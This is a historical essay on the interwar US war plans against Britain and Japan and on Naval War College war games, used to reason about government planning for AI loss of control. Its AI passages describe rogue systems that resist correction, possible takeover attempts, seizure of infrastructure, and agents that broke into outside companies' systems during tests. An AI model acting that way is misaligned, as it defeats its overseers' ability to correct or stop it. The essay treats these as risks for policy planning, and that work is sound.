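# Why militaries plan for wars they do not expect, and what that means for AI loss-of-control planning

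## The interwar color plans and AI loss of control

Between the two world wars, the United States Army and Navy wrote plans for about ten wars and smaller emergencies that the country might face. Historians call these the color plans because each took its name from a color that stood for the enemy or the place, such as Orange for Japan, Green for Mexico, and Red for the British Empire. They are a well-documented case of contingency planning, which means writing plans for events that may never happen.

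In 1930 Secretary of War Patrick Hurley and Secretary of the Navy Charles Francis Adams III approved War Plan Red, the American plan for a war with Britain, which the United States would fight mainly by invading Canada. It is the puzzling one among the color plans because Britain had been an American partner in the First World War, and almost nobody expected the two countries to fight each other. The historian John Major, in *War Plan Red* (1998), quotes an Army spokesman who said in 1928 that such a war "seems highly improbable in the near future".

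Governments now face a choice that looks similar, which is whether to plan for an AI crisis they may think unrealistic. Some researchers urge them to plan for people losing control of an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) observes that policy circles often place the idea closer to science fiction. The color plans show what one government gained and lost by planning for crises it thought unrealistic. How far that experience applies to AI depends a good deal on what officials mean by "unrealistic".

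### Who wrote the plans

The Joint Board, a committee of senior Army and Navy officers, was formally responsible for the color plans. Ray Cline's official Army history, *Washington Command Post* (1951), covers the board's history in the chapter *Early Interservice and International Staff Planning*. The secretaries of war and the navy set up the board in 1903, President Wilson suspended its meetings in 1914, and the secretaries revived it in 1919 with six members. From 1923 the members were the Army Chief of Staff, the Chief of Naval Operations, their deputies, and the heads of the two services' war plans divisions.

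The board commanded nobody, and its recommendations took effect only when both secretaries, and in some cases the President, approved them. Cline thought the board was unlikely to reach any conclusion when the Army and Navy flatly disagreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who later took over the board's work, note in their own history that the 1919 version had no more legal authority than the 1903 one.

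The detailed work fell to the eight officers of the Joint Planning Committee, four from each service's war plans division, according to another Army historian, Louis Morton, in *Germany First*. The Army's War Plans Division had only 14 officers in 1921 and 11 or 12 from 1922 to 1939, according to Cline's chapter on it, *The War Plans Division*. They also prepared studies for disarmament conferences and handled any staff problems outside the other divisions' fields. Those other divisions, for personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, each drafted the sections of the Army's plans in their own field. An approved plan stayed on file as an outline for commanders to follow if the President or the Chief of Staff ordered it into effect.

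The Army War College and the Naval War College worked alongside this planning system, with looser rules. Lieutenant Colonel Mike Loftus, writing in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, describes how students there reviewed the Orange plans, wrote their own versions and tried them out in war games. These were simulated conflicts in which players on opposing sides made decisions and umpires worked out the results. The students sometimes gave the planners feedback, but the colleges had a larger effect through their graduates, who went on to posts in the planning staffs and worked on the same plans in earnest. Loftus is arguing that the modern military should revive this arrangement, but the movement of officers from classroom to planning desk is the most important part of his account for understanding what officers learned from the plans.

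According to Carafano's *Beyond the Rainbow Plans* (2006), the State Department refused to take part in color planning or to give political guidance, arguing that doing so would undercut civilian leadership in making policy. Army and Navy officers therefore had to guess what foreign policy their wars would serve. Carafano, a defense analyst at the Heritage Foundation, blames this for the services planning against "representative" enemies and for the plans drifting away from the real world over the years. "Refused" may be a little strong for the whole period, since Cline describes Army planners as being in regular contact with the State Department. But the State, War and Navy Departments had no standing committee on such questions until April 1938.

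### The colors and the odds

The color system dates from 1904. Steven Ross, a historian of American war planning, lists the colors assigned to the main countries, and Major describes several of the smaller plans.

| Color | Enemy or place | How likely or serious the war seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Japan | The most probable war |
| Red | British Empire | "Highly improbable" (Army, 1928) |
| Red-Orange | Britain and Japan together | "Unlikely" (Army, 1923); "highly improbable" (naval intelligence, 1935) |
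| Black | Germany | Remote in the 1920s, when Germany had little military power |
| Green | Intervention in Mexico | Minor emergency |
| Tan | Intervention in Cuba | Minor emergency |
| Brown | Revolt in the Philippines | Minor emergency |
| Yellow | Expedition to China | Minor emergency |
| Blue | The United States itself | No particular war; a plan for general readiness |

Cline's label "minor emergency" describes the size of an operation, not its likelihood. American troops had entered Mexico twice in the 1910s, so another intervention there was plausible. The largest planned efforts were for the least likely events. Only Red and Red-Orange required general mobilization of the armed forces, and Cline considers both wars "highly improbable developments in international affairs".

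Cline writes that, apart from Orange, the early plans were "virtually meaningless" as strategy because they bore so little relation to the alliances and rivalries of the day. He values them for the practice they gave the officers who drew them up. The planners' own papers show that this judgment is not hindsight, although Cline was writing after 1945, when everyone knew whom the United States had fought. Morton quotes a 1923 Army draft in which the planners concede at the start that a British-Japanese coalition is unlikely "under existing conditions", and he reports that planners often put such remarks in their drafts. The Army's Chief of Staff approved an Army version of Red-Orange in June 1930 as a basis for a joint plan, but it never became one.

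Some officers worried more about Britain. In 1923 the American military attaché in London reported that the British were lining up Mexico, Japan and South America against the United States, and a quarrel over naval disarmament in 1927 set off talk of war. But the Army's 1928 argument for planning Red, as Major reconstructs it, rested on what Britain could do, whatever its intentions. Britain had the only navy that could bring an attack to the continental United States, and Canada lay next to the factories of the northeast. The Army therefore argued that possible British attacks should be "the governing consideration in our peacetime preparedness program". Many arguments for preparing against dangerous AI also start from capabilities and leave intentions aside. The Navy was never persuaded, and in 1939 one of its senior planners dismissed the work on Red as largely useless.

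The same offices wrote Plan Orange for a war they thought likely. Japan and the United States had real disputes, and Japan had acquired islands that lay across the American fleet's route to the Philippines. Morton counts at least half a dozen revisions of the plan between 1924 and 1938, each of which forced changes in the subordinate plans of both services and of garrisons from Panama to Manila. The planners were right that Japan would be the enemy, but they assumed a war in which neither side had allies, and that war never came. Orange is therefore a problem, as Red is, for the view that governments should plan only for probable events.

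### What "loss of control" means

A plan for AI loss of control also needs to define that event, and specialists have not agreed on what counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "loss of control" for cases in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents, can do many kinds of task.

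The previous year's edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses almost the same words. The difference matters considerably for planning. Suppose officials know how to stop a runaway system, but only by shutting down the data centers and power supply of a whole region. The newer wording covers this case, but the older wording might exclude it because the path to regaining control is clear. This is also the case in which a plan would help most. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on whether regaining control is impossible or only extremely costly. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only worthwhile effort is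 to make infrastructure harder for an AI system to seize beforehand. If it is extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover.

Other definitions are broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues from the research organization RAND, includes any situation where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization in London, distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date", and in its loosest usage it covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

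Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to ordinary software, and have been able to for a long time. The definition may well be sound, but a crisis plan based on it would always be in force.

"Rogue AI" is a narrower term than "loss of control". It means an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and resists correction. Gruetzemacher calls such a crisis adversarial. He separates it from accidental loss of control, which can happen, for instance, when many automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise, even though none of them is working against anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose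 control because they rely on AI for so many decisions. The color plans bear mainly on the adversarial case, because the major ones assumed an opponent who would respond to American moves. A war plan is a poor model for gradual dependence on AI, which involves no such opponent.

### Three meanings of "implausible"

An official who calls an event implausible may mean only that it is unlikely, even though he understands it well. War Plan Red fits this meaning almost perfectly. The planners had to invent a cause for the war, and settled on commercial rivalry, but they could plan the fighting itself with ordinary staff calculations. They could list Britain's battleships and work out how many troops it could land in Canada, and by which day.

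He may also mean that the event is politically unthinkable, so a government cannot be seen to consider it, however likely it is. An expedition to Mexico was thinkable, but an invasion of Canada would have been awkward to explain at any time, and more so after 1928, when the United States joined most of the world's governments in the Kellogg-Briand Pact renouncing war as an instrument of policy. Red therefore partly fits this meaning too, since an official who raised it risked offending a friendly power. Officials who raise rogue AI face a different embarrassment, because they risk sounding like readers of science fiction.

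A planner who says he does not expect an event may also mean that nobody understands it well enough to estimate its likelihood, and rogue AI mostly belongs in this category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experts who think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, and others who think even human extinction is plausible. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Researchers lack detailed models of how a crisis would unfold, and experts have not agreed on the level of capability at which the danger would justify mandatory safeguards. The report concludes that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". A staff officer working on War Plan Red was also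 uncertain about the timing, but he had a fair idea of the war's likelihood and a very good idea of its nature.

Skeptical experts might reply that they do have an estimate of the odds, and that it is low. A government that fully accepted their view would be in roughly the same position as the Red planners. But it would be choosing one side of a dispute about systems that nobody has yet built, and the evidence keeps changing. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. By August the Singapore Consensus cited new research on control-undermining behavior and on agents with a high degree of autonomy in cyber operations, and that summer AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. An estimate of the chance of losing control of AI would therefore need revising more often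 than an estimate of the chance of war with Britain, which could go unrevised for ten years without much harm.

The two kinds of doubt also call for different plans. Low odds are a reason to spend little, but unknown odds give no guidance on how much to spend. They also make detail risky, because a detailed plan may be wrong about the opponent itself, including what it can do, where it is running, and what it is trying to achieve. By contrast, the pages on railways and harbors in the plan for war with Britain would still have been right if that war had come.

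### Four tests

Four tests help a government decide whether to keep a standing plan for a rogue AI crisis that it regards as unrealistic. A standing plan is a contingency plan with an owner who keeps it up to date, unlike a study that someone writes once and shelves. The color plans faced all four tests in some form.

Cline credits the plans for unlikely wars with training value. Officers who had worked out how to move an army to Quebec had learned something about moving an army anywhere. It is less clear that officials who rehearse one imagined AI crisis learn something that applies to a different one.

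The color plans seem to have taken little effort, since the War Plans Division had only a dozen officers. But those officers could have been working on other plans, which was the Navy's complaint about War Plan Red. Few people in government understand advanced AI, and a plan about a fast-changing technology goes out of date sooner than a plan for seizing territory such as Nova Scotia.

Signalling is the effect a plan has on others who learn that it exists. For War Plan Red, those others were the British and the Canadians. For an AI plan, they would include voters, AI companies, rival governments and possibly the AI systems themselves. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures could deter an AI system that was considering an attempt to take over.

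The last test is whether work done for one imagined crisis can be reused in a different, real one. Red-Orange, the least realistic of the large plans, has the best reputation on this test. It planned for a war on two oceans against an alliance that never formed, but Morton judges that it proved "immensely useful" when American planners turned to the Second World War and the Rainbow plans that replaced the colors. How reassuring this is for AI planners depends on whether the war planners had learned something general or were lucky that a two-ocean war poses much the same problem whoever the enemies are.

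## How the United States planned a war with Britain it did not expect

American naval officers began thinking about a war with Britain within months of winning the First World War alongside it. In a memorandum of about January 1919, the Navy's Planning Section in London observed that the peace would leave Britain with the world's one great navy and the United States as its one possible rival. The officers listed several reasons why the two countries were unlikely to fight, including British investments in the United States, and then worked out how to fight such a war. *From Associates to Antagonists* (Gleason 2012), a master's thesis on the origins of War Plan Red, traces the plan to this memorandum and others like it. In September 1919 a naval commander, H. H. Frost, lectured on "The Red Plan" to new students at the Army's General Staff College. He told them that Britain was in no condition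 for another great war, but that American competition might drive it into one.

The work then went slowly. In December 1925 the head of the Army's War Plans Division told his staff that Red was now their important work and reminded them that Napoleon had dictated the plan for his 1805 campaign in about two hours, but they took more than four years to finish Red.

Britain and the United States did have a real quarrel for part of that time. In the summer of 1927, American, British and Japanese delegates met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but failed to agree. *War at the Peace Table* (Lisio, 2014) describes the result as a serious diplomatic rift between Britain and the United States, and Gleason puts the low point of the decade's relations in the two years that followed. But in April 1930 the two governments settled the naval dispute by a treaty signed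 in London. The American secretaries of war and the navy approved War Plan Red in May, a few weeks after the plan had lost its best justification.

### The estimate of the situation

American staff officers started a war plan with an "estimate of the situation". In this document they set out what each side wanted, what forces it had, what the geography allowed and what the enemy would probably do. They chose a course of action for their own side only after completing the estimate.

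For War Plan Red, the planners began with trade. *U.S. and Canada Prepare for War Against … Each Other?* (Shockley 2019), a short account from the National Archives, quotes their view that American commercial expansion would become a "menace" to British living standards. They reasoned that Britain would therefore try to destroy American shipping and foreign trade, and to take American possessions overseas and control of the Panama Canal. Major calls this diagnosis "remarkably Leninist". The naval officers of 1919 had already made the same argument.

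The next step was to count the enemy's forces and work out when they could arrive. Major gives these figures from the Navy's version of the plan, issued in February 1931:

| Time after the outbreak of war | What Britain could bring to Canada |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 13 air squadrons, by aircraft carrier |
| 30 days | 30 air squadrons, by cargo ship |
| 40 days | A fleet at Halifax with 14 battleships, 4 battle cruisers, 5 aircraft carriers, 38 cruisers, 130 destroyers and 34 submarines |
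| 60 days | 148,000 troops, with divisions from India, Australia and other parts of the Empire to follow |
| Eventually | About 2.5 million men, including Canadians |

The totals were not stable. Gleason, citing the joint Army and Navy estimate, gives 1.29 million British and Canadian troops over the first year.

The planners inferred from these numbers what Britain would do. An army would gather around Montreal and Quebec and march south to capture or destroy the war industries of the northeastern United States, while aircraft bombed Washington, New York and Pittsburgh. Other forces would attack the Great Lakes waterways, which carried nearly 90 percent of America's iron ore to the smelters. Australia would probably lead an expedition against the Philippines. The planners also worked out what the dominions would ask for at the peace conference, where Canada might claim all of Alaska.

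All this depended on the generous assumption that British diplomats would have arranged matters in Europe so well that Britain could send its forces across the Atlantic. One American staff officer wondered whether the British would instead get by without a clear plan, as they had before, but his colleagues decided that they would not.

### Invading Canada

The planners expected a long war, which they hoped to win through the "economic exhaustion" of the United Kingdom. They planned to drive British forces out of the Western Hemisphere, mainly by occupying Canada (which they called Crimson), but did not propose to invade Britain.

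In outline, the plan called for a force of 25,000 men to sail to Halifax and capture the port before British reinforcements could use it. A full field army would assemble east of Lake Champlain and take Montreal and Quebec. Farther west, troops would cross the border at three points to protect the Niagara power stations, Detroit, and the canal at Sault Ste. Marie between Lake Superior and Lake Huron. Another force would take Winnipeg and cut the Canadian Pacific Railway. If these operations succeeded, the Army would move on to the factories of southern Ontario, the nickel mines at Sudbury, and the Vancouver area.

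The Navy had the smaller role in Canada but sole responsibility for the Caribbean. It would guard the Panama Canal and stop Latin American oil from reaching Britain. If the Canadian campaign went well, the Marines would seize Jamaica, Bermuda, Trinidad and the Bahamas. Based on war games at the Naval War College, the planners had decided to keep the main fleet in the western Atlantic and wait for a good opportunity to fight.

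A committee of the Naval War College's class of 1894 had already written a plan for attacking Halifax. The plan appears in the U.S. Navy's *The United States Plans Invasion of Nova Scotia, Canada*.

Geography and railways shaped much of the rest of the planning, as a study that two officers at the Army War College finished in December 1935 shows. *A 1935 US Plan for Invasion of Canada* (Rudmin, 1995) reproduces its text. Both of Canada's transcontinental railway systems passed through Winnipeg, about 60 miles north of the border, so an army that held the city could cut the country in two. Sudbury produced about 82 percent of the world's nickel, which the officers thought indispensable in war. They also warned that winter would make large operations extremely difficult from November to mid-April.

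Two often-repeated details of War Plan Red, the advance on Vancouver along Route 99 and the landing at St. Margarets Bay near Halifax, appear in this study, which is separate from the plan the secretaries had approved five years earlier.

### The holes in the plan

The planners admitted that their own side was badly prepared. In the summer of 1930 the Regular Army had 102,700 officers and men in the continental United States. The National Guard would add 175,000 and the Organized Reserve 120,000, for a total of just under 400,000, but the mobilization behind the plan called for 4.6 million. The Army Air Corps was too weak to do much, and the fleet was on the Pacific coast to deter Japan. Rushing the fleet through the Panama Canal might itself start the war, and a British air strike on the locks would badly delay its passage.

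The Navy said it could not properly support the invasion of Canada without Halifax as a base. But in February 1929 the Army's director of Military Intelligence advised against landing there, because the Royal Navy would already be there. The planners then made the landing conditional on circumstances at the outbreak of war and left the decision to the President. Major regards this as effectively cancelling it. An overland attack was hardly better, since the planners judged Nova Scotia's roads and railways "entirely inadequate" for large forces.

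The plan's most serious flaw was that Canada might stay out of the war. The estimate that Shockley quotes describes Canadian participation as "advantageous" to the United States because the Americans would then be free to overrun the country with their greater numbers. But according to the naval historian Christopher Bell, in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1997), the planners thought Canada would probably declare itself neutral, and they had not worked out how to attack Britain if Canada did so. They advised rejecting a declaration of neutrality unless Canada let American forces occupy some of its ports and territory until the war ended. Canada would hardly be neutral if it agreed to this, so Rudmin is close to right when he writes elsewhere that the Americans meant to invade a neutral Canada anyway.

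People outside the planning staffs had also seen the problem. An unsigned online essay, *Anglo American War of 1928* (2012), describes a lunch in July 1927 at which Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, discussed a possible war with the British ambassador. Hoover predicted that Canada would declare neutrality. Three years later, when Hoover was President, two members of his Cabinet approved a plan that depended on Canada fighting, and they did not need his consent to do so.

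Canadian neutrality also became more plausible as the plan aged. In December 1931 the British Parliament recognized the legislative independence of Canada and the other dominions, and in 1939 Canada declared war on Germany a week after Britain did.

An AI plan could easily have the same gap. Planners might work out in detail how to shut down a rogue system, but assume that it runs on computers their government can order switched off. If the computers were in a friendly country whose government saw no emergency, those details would be useless, and the hard part would be a negotiation that nobody had prepared for.

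### The amendments, and the story about poison gas

In October 1934 the two secretaries approved an amendment for the immediate bombing of Halifax, Montreal and Quebec City "on as large a scale as practicable". They also approved a separate amendment that directed the Army to prepare for chemical warfare and authorized its use from the start of hostilities. Floyd Rudmin, a psychologist and fierce critic of the plan, quotes both in CounterPunch's *Secret War Plans and the Malady of American Militarism* (2006), and the words he quotes on gas name no city. Popular accounts often have the Americans opening the war with a poison gas attack on Halifax, which seems to combine the two amendments.

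The secretaries did approve the use of gas. According to Rudmin, the officers who proposed it argued that it would make Canada surrender quickly and so save American lives. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas in war, but the Senate had never approved it.

Two Cabinet members would probably not have agreed to this so quietly if they had thought war was near. One case is weak evidence, but drastic measures may be approved more easily in a plan that nobody expects to use. That is a reason to be careful with AI plans, which might include cutting off electricity or communications to a whole region.

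The last amendment came in May 1935, when General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's Chief of Staff, had Vancouver added to the priority targets. A year later the Army staff called the plan a low priority. In October 1936 a new Chief of Staff declared it obsolete and ordered his officers not to revise or replace it.

The joint plan lasted more than two and a half years after this. In May 1939 Admiral William Leahy, the Chief of Naval Operations, called it "wholly inapplicable to present conditions", though he thought some of its directives might suit another large war in the Atlantic. In June the Joint Board decided to stop work on Red but keep the file. Shockley says the plan was declassified in 1974, while American Heritage gives November 1975 and adds that the State Department objected.

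### Why officers wrote it

Historians have mostly treated Red as practice. Steven Ross thinks it had no serious political rationale. Gleason quotes another writer who suggested that its purpose was "to give colonels and captains something to do".

Good evidence supports one version of this view. The figure of 4.6 million men came from the War Department's General Mobilization Plan of 1928, and Major concludes that Red was little more than a theoretical way of testing it. That makes sense, because few other enemies could have required so large an army, and a landing in Cuba certainly would not have. The work on Red helped show that the target was wildly ambitious, especially during the Depression. In 1936 the Chief of Staff cut the mobilization targets sharply and abandoned Red.

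The size of the British navy was another documented reason for planning a war with Britain. In 1919, the officers in London recommended that the United States treat that navy as "the maximum probable force which we must be prepared to meet". The Army used the same reasoning in 1928.

Gleason thinks the practice theory misses something more important, that the officers of 1919 were afraid of Britain. They had watched Britain use its blockade against neutral trade during the war, and they believed that Britain had fought every previous commercial rival and won. The papers he quotes show that their suspicion was sincere, at least in the Navy.

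But those papers are eleven years older than the approved plan, and the Navy had another reason to write them, which was to argue for more ships. The 1919 memoranda used the British fleet as the standard for the size of fleet the Navy needed, and a Navy that feared only Japan would have had a weaker case for matching it. This motive is an inference, and the Navy could have both feared Britain and wanted more ships. Major thinks the Navy saw Japan as the real threat all along. Gleason's evidence explains very well why officers began to think about Red, but it is less convincing on why the Army finished the plan in 1930.

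Germany's weakness after the First World War is probably enough to explain why officers planned for other enemies. German crews had sunk most of their own fleet in 1919, and the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. Another explanation is that public opinion would not let the Army plan for another war with Germany, so officers turned to enemies that nobody took seriously, but this seems to be a later guess. Gleason does show that President Wilson distrusted war planning, but he traces this to a crisis with Japan in 1913.

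Of these motives, testing the mobilization plan applies best to AI. A government could use a rogue AI crisis as its hardest test case, to find out whether its emergency powers and communications would hold up, without deciding how likely the crisis was. It would then have to accept, as the Army did in 1936, that such a plan has no further use once the test is over.

### What Canada and Britain did instead

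Canada planned for the same war. In April 1921 Lieutenant Colonel James "Buster" Sutherland Brown, the Canadian army's director of military operations and intelligence, wrote Defence Scheme No. 1. If an American invasion seemed imminent, fast-moving Canadian columns would cross the border and occupy Seattle, Great Falls, Minneapolis and Albany. Brown wanted to draw American troops away from Canada long enough for help to arrive from Britain and the rest of the Empire, though he had little hope of holding the cities.

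The scheme was bolder than Red and had much less authority behind it. *From the Stacks*, an online essay about the scheme, describes it as largely an internal army discussion that the army never fully disclosed to the government. This was dangerous because the scheme only worked if Canada moved early, so ministers might have had to decide within days whether to attack the United States, based on a plan they had not seen. General Andrew McNaughton, the Chief of the General Staff, cancelled the scheme in 1928, two years before the Americans approved theirs.

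Britain never wrote a formal plan for war with the United States, but Bell has reconstructed its naval officers' ideas about how to fight one. They would send the main fleet to a base in the Western Hemisphere, probably Bermuda, and attack the American fleet from there, while other ships protected the Empire's trade. They hoped for a stalemate that would make Americans tired of the war.

The British did not intend to defend Canada. Bell found that they thought they could send troops there if the Canadians asked, but believed that the country was impossible to hold and that they could survive its loss. The Admiralty warned in a memorandum of October 1919 that sending an army would commit the Empire to an "unlimited land war" in which the Americans had every advantage.

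The three countries had incompatible ideas of the same war. Brown was counting on a British army that the Admiralty did not want to send, and the American planners had built their estimate around its arrival. The Americans had good figures for Britain's ships and regiments, and inferred Britain's intentions from what those forces could do. This worked badly even with a country whose language, history and newspapers they knew well. Anyone planning for a rogue AI will be tempted to do the same, because it is easier to test what a system can do than what it would do.

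Some British statesmen thought war with the United States was possible. Winston Churchill wrote in 1927 that it was right to go on calling it "unthinkable", but that "everyone knows that this is not true." Still, the government did not arrange its defenses around the possibility. In what became known as the Ten Year Rule, the Cabinet had told the armed services in August 1919 to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years.

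The rule limited spending but did not forbid planning. The Admiralty planned for a war with Japan throughout the 1920s, so the rule alone cannot explain why Britain had no plan for a war with America. A better explanation is that British officers saw cooperation with the United States as the best way to keep the peace, and doubted that they could win outright in a war against it.

Britain's decision not to write a plan for this war did it no harm. The Ten Year Rule has a worse reputation, largely because of a change that Churchill made as Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1928. Until then the Cabinet had needed to renew the assumption from time to time. Churchill persuaded his colleagues to let the ten years begin again each day. The Cabinet was still supposed to review the assumption every year, but anyone who thought war was getting closer now had to make the case.

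The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had occupied Manchuria and attacked Shanghai, but even then it did not promise the armed services more money. Historians disagree about how much the rule contributed to Britain's later weakness, since the Depression would have kept budgets low anyway. But the 1928 change was a mistake regardless of how much it weakened Britain, because it let an assumption about the future continue without anyone having to defend it. A government that decides not to plan for a rogue AI crisis is also making an assumption about the future, and it should set a date when that assumption expires unless someone justifies it again.

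## What planning and war games taught officers

Cline valued the plans for unlikely wars as practice. Officers also got much of their practice from war games, which they spent most of a year playing at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. In *The Blue Sword*, Vlahos (1980) counted surviving records of 318 games from 1919 to 1941. The class of 1932 spent 304 of the 326 days between early July and late May on war games.

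### How a game ran

A game started with a written problem that set out each side's mission, its forces and what it knew of the enemy. The Naval History and Heritage Command has published one that the class of 1922 received. It put the students into the Battle of Jutland, the 1916 clash of the British and German fleets, at 3:48 in the afternoon. The instructors gave "Training in quick decision" as their first motive.

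In the longer games, each side then wrote an estimate of the situation, like the one behind War Plan Red. Both teams at Newport were American, but each did its best to beat the other. In the Hoover Institution webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), the naval historian Norman Friedman contrasted this with Japanese practice. Japanese officers, he said, acted out their own operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong. Wong writes in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* that game directors sometimes made the teams change places, so that officers had to carry out a plan their opponents had written.

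A big game began on charts. Each team drew the tracks of its ships on gridded tracing paper without seeing the other team's. Umpires combined the tracks on a master plot and told the players when their fleets had met. Everyone then moved to a hall with a tiled floor and pushed lead ships across it. Eight inches of floor represented 2,000 yards, and each move covered three minutes of battle. Wooden screens hid the fleets from each other until they came within sight.

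The rules eventually ran to 160 pages. They rated ships by how many hits from 14-inch shells they could take before sinking: 15 to 20 for a battleship, three to five for a cruiser, and usually one for a destroyer. Working out the gunfire for a single move took 45 calculations, with corrections for range, smoke, sun glare and the roll of the ship. Jon Scott Logel, a historian in the college's war gaming department, told the Hoover Institution audience that in the 1930s umpires could need 57 minutes to settle three minutes of fighting.

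After a war game, the players and staff held a critique. Players sometimes said that the operation they had just played out, a dash across the Pacific to save the Philippines, "could not be done".

### Japan for campaigns, Britain for battles

Vlahos classes 136 of the games as strategic, in which students ran a whole campaign, and 106 as purely tactical, in which they fought one battle. Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 campaigns. His list of games seems to include a few more campaigns against Britain than those figures allow, but Japan was still by far the most common enemy.

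Officers learned to move and supply a fleet across an ocean mainly by practicing the one war the Navy thought probable, which is evidence against the claim that implausible wars provided the training. In a thesis on the Navy's preparations for that war, Lieutenant Commander John V. Russell calls it a "luxury" to have known where the next naval war would probably happen, and against whom.

Britain was the enemy in 52 of the 106 tactical games, Japan in 49, and a German-Italian coalition in five. Of the 71 games in which two lines of battleships met, 48 were against Britain. The Royal Navy was the hardest opponent available, while the instructors expected a war with Japan to be a messy series of smaller fights. Britain was in effect a practice opponent, and the class of 1940 was still playing games against it for control of the Caribbean.

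In a 1923 game that the college called the Battle of the Emerald Bank, British gunfire sank all 18 American battleships. The Americans won in 1924, but only by sacrificing destroyers in a mass torpedo attack. In 1925 Captain J. M. Reeves, the head of the tactics department, concluded that the fleet could not win a gun duel with the British and would have to add deck armor and learn to hit at much longer range. The Navy modernized nine battleships between 1926 and 1934. By 1937 Reeves, now commander of the fleet, reported that it could smother an enemy at 30,000 yards.

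Planning for a war that almost nobody expected may have helped improve the fleet by giving officers a standard to measure it against, but the standard was not very reliable. According to Friedman, Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, greatly overstated how hard British guns hit because he wanted to show that the 1922 Washington naval treaty was a bad deal. With the correct figures, the American fleet did rather better. Reeves's later figures, which gave the British an advantage in effective fire of anywhere from 35 to 400 percent, also look odd. Some of the alarm was probably false, though longer-ranged guns would have been useful against any enemy. A planner who uses an imaginary AI system as the toughest available opponent also risks exaggerating its abilities, and has even less chance of checking the figures.

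### The Army's students

Students at the Army War College in Washington also played war games, and they wrote war plans for the General Staff. In *The Road to Rainbow* (2003), the historian Henry Gole found that classes there in the 1930s worked on coalition wars in which the United States had allies and faced several enemies at once.

The official color plans mostly assumed that the United States would fight without allies, so the students' exercises were closer to the war that came. In the 1930s, fighting another war alongside allies was an unpopular idea, and few people thought it likely. Gole's finding therefore supports practicing for unlikely wars, but specifically by letting students choose new scenarios, which was easier than getting two Cabinet secretaries to approve a new plan.

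Newport moved somewhat in the same direction. Vlahos lists a game for the class of 1934 in which the Soviet Union fought on the American side, and others for 1938 and 1939 with the Dutch as allies. In the 1939 game, 400,000 American troops were waiting in Java to retake the Philippines. Friedman's claim that the Navy's players expected to fight Japan alone is therefore a little too strong.

### Nimitz and the kamikazes

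The most quoted evidence that the games were useful comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who studied at Newport in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war. He said that officers there had gamed a war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing in the real war came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics".

Nimitz made the remark in a lecture at the Naval War College in 1960, and Sea History (2020) says that he was playing to his audience. Logel says that Nimitz and the college settled the now familiar wording in letters in 1962. An essay for the Hoover Institution calls the quotation part of a myth. The quotation is also untrue as worded, because the attack on Pearl Harbor badly surprised the Navy. Friedman adds that the people who ran the games did not know about Japan's torpedoes.

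Nimitz left better evidence from before the war. In his 1923 student thesis, which Wong quotes, he wrote that the fleet would need "a series of bases westward of Oahu". He thought Japan might stop resisting once it was completely cut off, before the Americans had to fight on Japanese soil. That is a good outline of the war he later fought, written without hindsight. On December 2, 1941, he was back in Newport to address the students. By Logel's summary, he told them that graduates could think about a problem in similar ways, act independently and still carry out a common plan. This claim is more modest than the one about the kamikazes and much easier to believe.

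Supporters of the games also point to the other graduates. They include Ernest King, who led the wartime Navy, and William Halsey, Raymond Spruance and Richmond Kelly Turner, who commanded fleets and landings in the Pacific. Spruance and Turner had also taught there in the mid-1930s. But the Navy chose its students fairly carefully between the wars, and Friedman writes in a separate essay for the Hoover Institution that the Navy's War Plans Division took only officers who had been through the games. Attendance was part of the route to high command, so even a complete count of the graduates who became wartime commanders would mostly show whom the Navy had already chosen.

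### What the games changed

In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that the games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning a battleship fleet into one built around aircraft carriers. His most impressive example is the big game of 1933.

Before the 1933 war game, the American plan for war with Japan had usually been a quick voyage to Manila. In the game, Japanese destroyers attacked the American fleet twice at night with torpedoes, and only seven of its battleships reached the Philippines undamaged. By the usual measure the Americans had still won, because they had more ships. But Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, pointed out that the damaged battleships would sink at anchor because the southern Philippines had no docks to repair them. The Japanese would go home, repair their ships and win the war. His report, which compared the game with earlier ones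 back to 1928, went to the Chief of Naval Operations, who changed the plan to a slower advance from island to island.

The slower advance was an old idea. Vlahos describes a 1911 plan from the same college in which the fleet took the Marshall and Caroline Islands on its way west, and Nimitz had written about island bases in 1923. An Army officer remarked after the 1933 game that the Army had known all along that Manila would fall before the fleet arrived. According to Friedman, American codebreakers had also watched Japan rehearse a good counter to the existing plan, but the Navy had not changed it. The game seems to have mattered because officers spent weeks watching their own ships get hit, which made a known objection impossible to ignore.

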